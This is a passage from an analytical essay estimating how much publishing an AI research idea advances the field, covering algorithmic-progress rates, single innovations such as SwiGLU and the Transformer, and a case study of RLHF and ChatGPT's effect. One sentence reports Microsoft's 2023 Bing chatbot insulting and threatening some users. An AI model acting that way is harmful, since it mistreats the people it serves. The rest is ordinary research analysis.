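If the wait is three months, the field is two months ahead for three months. The lead then ends, because a rival would have published the same idea by that point. A milestone due in month 3 without the idea arrives in month 1. A milestone due in month 4 arrives in month 2, but the rival's paper would have brought it forward to month 3, so the advance is one month. Anything due in month 5 or later arrives no earlier than it would have with the rival's paper alone.

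The advance is therefore at most the smaller of the wait and the size. A tenfold gain has a size of 25 months at the same yearly rate, but with a three-month wait it puts the field at most three months ahead.

Part of the gain may last if researchers use the saving to do research faster. If the idea made all research 5% faster for those three months, the field would keep 0.15 months of progress, or four to five days.

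### Which yearly gain to use

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved every eight to nine months. The figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

A newer estimate that includes post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, is much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the 1.2-fold gain is worth 29 days instead of two months. Across the interval, it is worth between 17 days and a little over three months.

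These estimates are so uncertain because there is little data. Companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used, and models reach the top scores on most benchmarks too soon for anyone to track progress on one for long. A tenfold yearly gain is also hard to reconcile with how similar successive models look. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs but came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a roughly million-fold gain between them. Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the gain, along with a few ideas whose benefit grows with scale.

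Direct experiments give lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes and text together gave a yearly gain of 1.57. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added up the effects of individual innovations and got 2.1. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the rate at about 1.6 when data and model size are held fixed.

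Other estimates are based on what models can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, which includes gains from post-training, and arrives at 3.5. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of a general capability index.

| What the rate covers | Yearly gain (g) | Worth of a 1.2-fold gain |
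|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small experiments | 1.57 | 4.9 months |
| Pretraining, summed from single innovations | 2.1 | 2.9 months |
| Pretraining, historical test results | 3 | 2.0 months |
| Length of tasks, including post-training | 3.5 | 1.7 months |
| All training, Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 0.95 months |
| Cheapest model to reach a given level | 60 | 0.5 months |

The rates differ by a factor of almost forty, but the months differ only by a factor of nine, since the formula uses the logarithm of g. Errors in g therefore change the result fairly little, provided that G and g measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that three well-known estimates of three- or fourfold a year agree only by coincidence. One, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models, while the other two concern training. An engineer who has cut training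 costs by a fifth shouldn't compare that with the rate at which models get cheaper to run.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that computing budgets for notable models also grow about 4.1-fold a year. If g is 3, effective computing power grows about 12-fold a year from both sources, and the field makes up a missing 1.2-fold gain in 26 days instead of two months. The formula with g alone therefore gives a loose upper limit on the catch-up time whenever budgets are rising.

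The rate of progress may also have risen since Epoch AI's estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, now thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. If the whole field moved twice as fast, the same efficiency gain would equal half as many months of progress. But METR's estimate is only for Anthropic, and it probably overstates how fast the whole field is moving.

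### What single innovations were worth

Gundlach and colleagues measured G for several well-known innovations. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same score on unseen text. For mixture of experts, which sends each word through only part of the network, they used other researchers' results. The table converts the gain from each innovation into months.

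| Innovation | Gain (G) | Months at g = 3 | Months at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (an activation function) | 1.17 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rotary encoding (of word positions) | 1.44 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| AdamW instead of simpler gradient descent | 1.67 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Mixture of experts | about 2 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Transformer instead of LSTM, at 2017 budgets | about 77 | 47 | 23 |

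These sizes are probably too large for the small innovations. When the researchers reversed four changes made since 2017 all at once, the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. At g = 3, that is three months of progress instead of fourteen. Removing a component from a modern network can overstate its original value because the rest of the network was designed around it. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since another way of interpreting the same training runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33. But Patel and Han's results have the same pattern. Their yearly gains of 1.24 from model recipes and 1.51 from data multiply to 1.87, above the 1.57 they measured for both together.

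The Transformer's gain depends on how much computing power people use. In the experiments it was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. The 77-fold figure for 2017 budgets is an extrapolation, and by 2023 budgets the extrapolated gain reaches 352-fold. These figures rest on models that were tiny by 2023 standards, and Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain at between 3-fold and 46-fold. Even a 46-fold gain equals 42 months of progress at g = 3, so the size of the gain hardly limits the advance, which depends almost entirely on the length of the wait.

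The same is true of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis that found them as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues report the analysis's estimate as equivalent to ten times the pretraining budget. That equals between 12 months of progress (at g = 10) and 25 months (at g = 3), which is longer than most people would guess the wait to be.

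The two kinds of idea also overlap. Patel and Han found that model recipes improved efficiency less than data did, but think the recipes mattered mostly because they made larger training runs possible. Large runs can fail in ways that small ones don't, such as when updates to the network's weights grow out of control or memory runs out. Moving a normalization step might save a small model some computing power and also determine whether a huge one can be trained at all. An engineer who tested such an idea only on small models would conclude that it was worth a few months of progress and miss that later work depended on it.

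### The typical advance and the average advance

Suppose 90% of ideas have a wait of three months, 10% have a wait of five years, and later work needs all of them. The typical idea advances the field by three months. The average advance is 8.7 months (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60), and the ideas with five-year waits account for 6 of those months, about 70%.

Someone who wants to know what will probably happen if they publish should expect a wait of three months, but a policy for hundreds of papers should be based on the average, because the policy's total effect depends on it. The average is also much harder to learn from experience. If we checked 20 past ideas at random, there would be a 12% chance that none of them had a five-year wait, and we would then estimate the average as three months.

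The limit on size changes this calculation considerably. A 1.2-fold saving with a five-year wait is worth only two months at any one time, although the field keeps that lead for almost five years. Suppose later work needs only a fifth of the long-wait ideas, and every other idea is a 1.2-fold saving. Then 98% of ideas are worth at most two months and 2% are worth five years, so the average is about 3.2 months, more than a third of which comes from the 2%. The dangerous cases combine a long wait with an effect that more spending could not achieve.

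Ideas that combine a large gain with a long wait should become rarer as computing power grows, at least among ideas whose benefit grows with it. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100, so almost anyone who tried it would notice. The wait for such an idea would probably be several years at a small scale and much shorter at a large one. This argument doesn't apply to ideas that nobody would think to try.

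### What makes an advance smaller or larger

Slow adoption reduces the benefit of publishing an idea earlier only in some circumstances. Noam Shazeer of Google published SwiGLU in February 2020, and two of the first prominent language models to use it, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA, appeared in April 2022 and February 2023. If engineers always needed two years to trust a new component, publishing it three months earlier would still bring its use forward by three months. But if they adopted it when they next redesigned their models, publishing earlier would make no difference. The second case seems more likely for small improvements, which companies tend to adopt in batches.

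An idea also advances the field less when it has substitutes. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold gain from AdamW over simpler gradient descent, but they cite later work showing that the gap becomes very small with the right settings. Without AdamW, engineers would have had a strong reason to find those settings sooner.

Small computing budgets can also hold an idea back. Gundlach and colleagues point out that when an idea's benefit grows with scale, companies with large computing budgets gain far more from it than companies with small ones. Discovering such an idea early does little to speed up progress until budgets have grown.

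Research also continues during a wait. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of such waits using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because each new AI model has to wait in turn. Gould and Bostock still consider them small, and explain that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A field that lacks one idea likewise continues with its older methods. These figures are forecasts, so they are evidence of how the forecasters think research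 works rather than measurements.

An advance can be larger than the size formula suggests if a publication attracts new people and money. Other companies may learn from a good result that a line of work is worth pursuing, and then invest in much more than the original idea. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Google and Microsoft both hurried to release rivals. OpenAI had trained it with a method that came out of safety research, so it has also become the main test case for whether safety work speeds up AI.

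### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly.

The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish the method for video games and simulated robots |
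| September 2019 | OpenAI applies it to a language model |
| September 2020 | OpenAI uses it to improve summaries |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes models trained with it the default for its customers |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

In the 2023 post, Christiano argues that the work did little to speed up AI. He guesses that his own part in RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The two guesses are consistent, since 0.2 to 0.4% of four years is three to six days. He calls the figures wild guesses, and they cover only his own contribution, not RLHF as a whole.

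He mainly argues that other companies would have adopted RLHF once it made money, and that simpler methods worked nearly as well in the meantime. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, then used RLHF for text-davinci-003, released just before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. He believes ChatGPT became so popular mostly because OpenAI had trained it to talk with users as an assistant and made it easy to reach, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have hidden what models could do, making growth slower at first but faster later.

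Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, saying that only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half since GPT-3. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument, but DeepMind had also published a language model trained with RLHF by March 2022, which weakens it.

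Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how many weeks of AI progress to attribute to ChatGPT's release. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion in one year would be 2 to 5% of it. If progress were proportional to investment, that would be worth 7 to 18 days. Christiano estimated less than a week for a single year's increase, because of diminishing returns, and one to four weeks for the whole effect of the release. Habryka thought the money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went into building the most powerful systems, which would raise the 7 to 18 days to 3 to 13 weeks. He also gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race between companies, and settled on 8 to 16 weeks.

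Both estimates are about ChatGPT, and it isn't clear how much of its effect came from RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users, and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. If so, a company without RLHF might not have had a product it could sell. Other commenters replied that Microsoft had probably just trained its chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 didn't. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is also uncertain, because they may have had different training data.

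The size formula doesn't give a clear answer for RLHF either. RLHF barely changes how well a model predicts text, so its gain is about 1 and its size about zero on the measure that Gundlach and colleagues use. Its size looks enormous if the gain is measured by user preference. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Treating that as a 135-fold saving gives 26 to 54 months of progress, depending on g. That figure isn't credible, because part of the gain came from imitation learning and a small model that follows instructions well doesn't match a larger one in other ways.

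The dates give little evidence of how long the basic idea would have taken without Christiano and his colleagues. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, which suggests a long wait. A team based mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained a summarizing model on rewards learned from human ratings in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first language-model paper. But the 2017 paper was public by then, so this is not good evidence of an independent discovery. DeepMind had co-written that paper, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so neither company's work on the idea shows what would have happened without the paper.

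The 2017 idea had almost no commercial effect for nearly five years, because it needed language models good enough to be worth talking to. The relevant wait therefore runs from about 2021, when such models existed, to when someone would have worked out RLHF for them. With so much money at stake by 2022, that could have taken anywhere from a few months to two years. Imitation learning would have covered part of the delay, since text-davinci-002 was trained that way and was on sale eight months before ChatGPT.

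The dates are good evidence against an advance of several years. They fit an advance of a few weeks, but they don't rule out Christiano's estimate of a few days or Habryka's of 16 weeks. Christiano is probably right that his own contribution was small next to the whole field, but his argument is easiest to make for a method that many companies were about to need. The argument would not apply to a safety result with a use that nobody else was looking for.

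One commenter objected that if others would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's safety work had achieved nothing either. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to get things done sooner. This is fair, but it applies to RLHF's effect on capabilities as well as to its safety benefit.

### Estimates by type of idea

The recorded gaps below come from dated cases. The waits and advances are rough judgements based on those cases and the two limits, using a yearly gain of 3 to 10.

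| Type of idea | Recorded gap | Plausible wait | Plausible advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small saving that many engineers want, such as speculative decoding | Weeks to two months | Weeks to a year | Up to three months, and none once the wait is over |
| New ability announced without its method, such as o1 | Four months, for followers | Several months to two years | A few months to a year |
| Major new design, such as the Transformer | None recorded | One to five years, less as computing power grows | Several months to a few years |
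| Safety method with an obvious commercial use, such as RLHF | Weeks, between teams that could read the same earlier paper | A few months to two years from when models can use it | Days to four months |
| Famous problem that a strong enough model can solve, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Hours | Weeks | Almost none for AI itself |
| Use that nobody was looking for | None recorded | Years or decades | None if people ignore it, otherwise up to the smaller of the two limits, or the whole wait if later work needs it |
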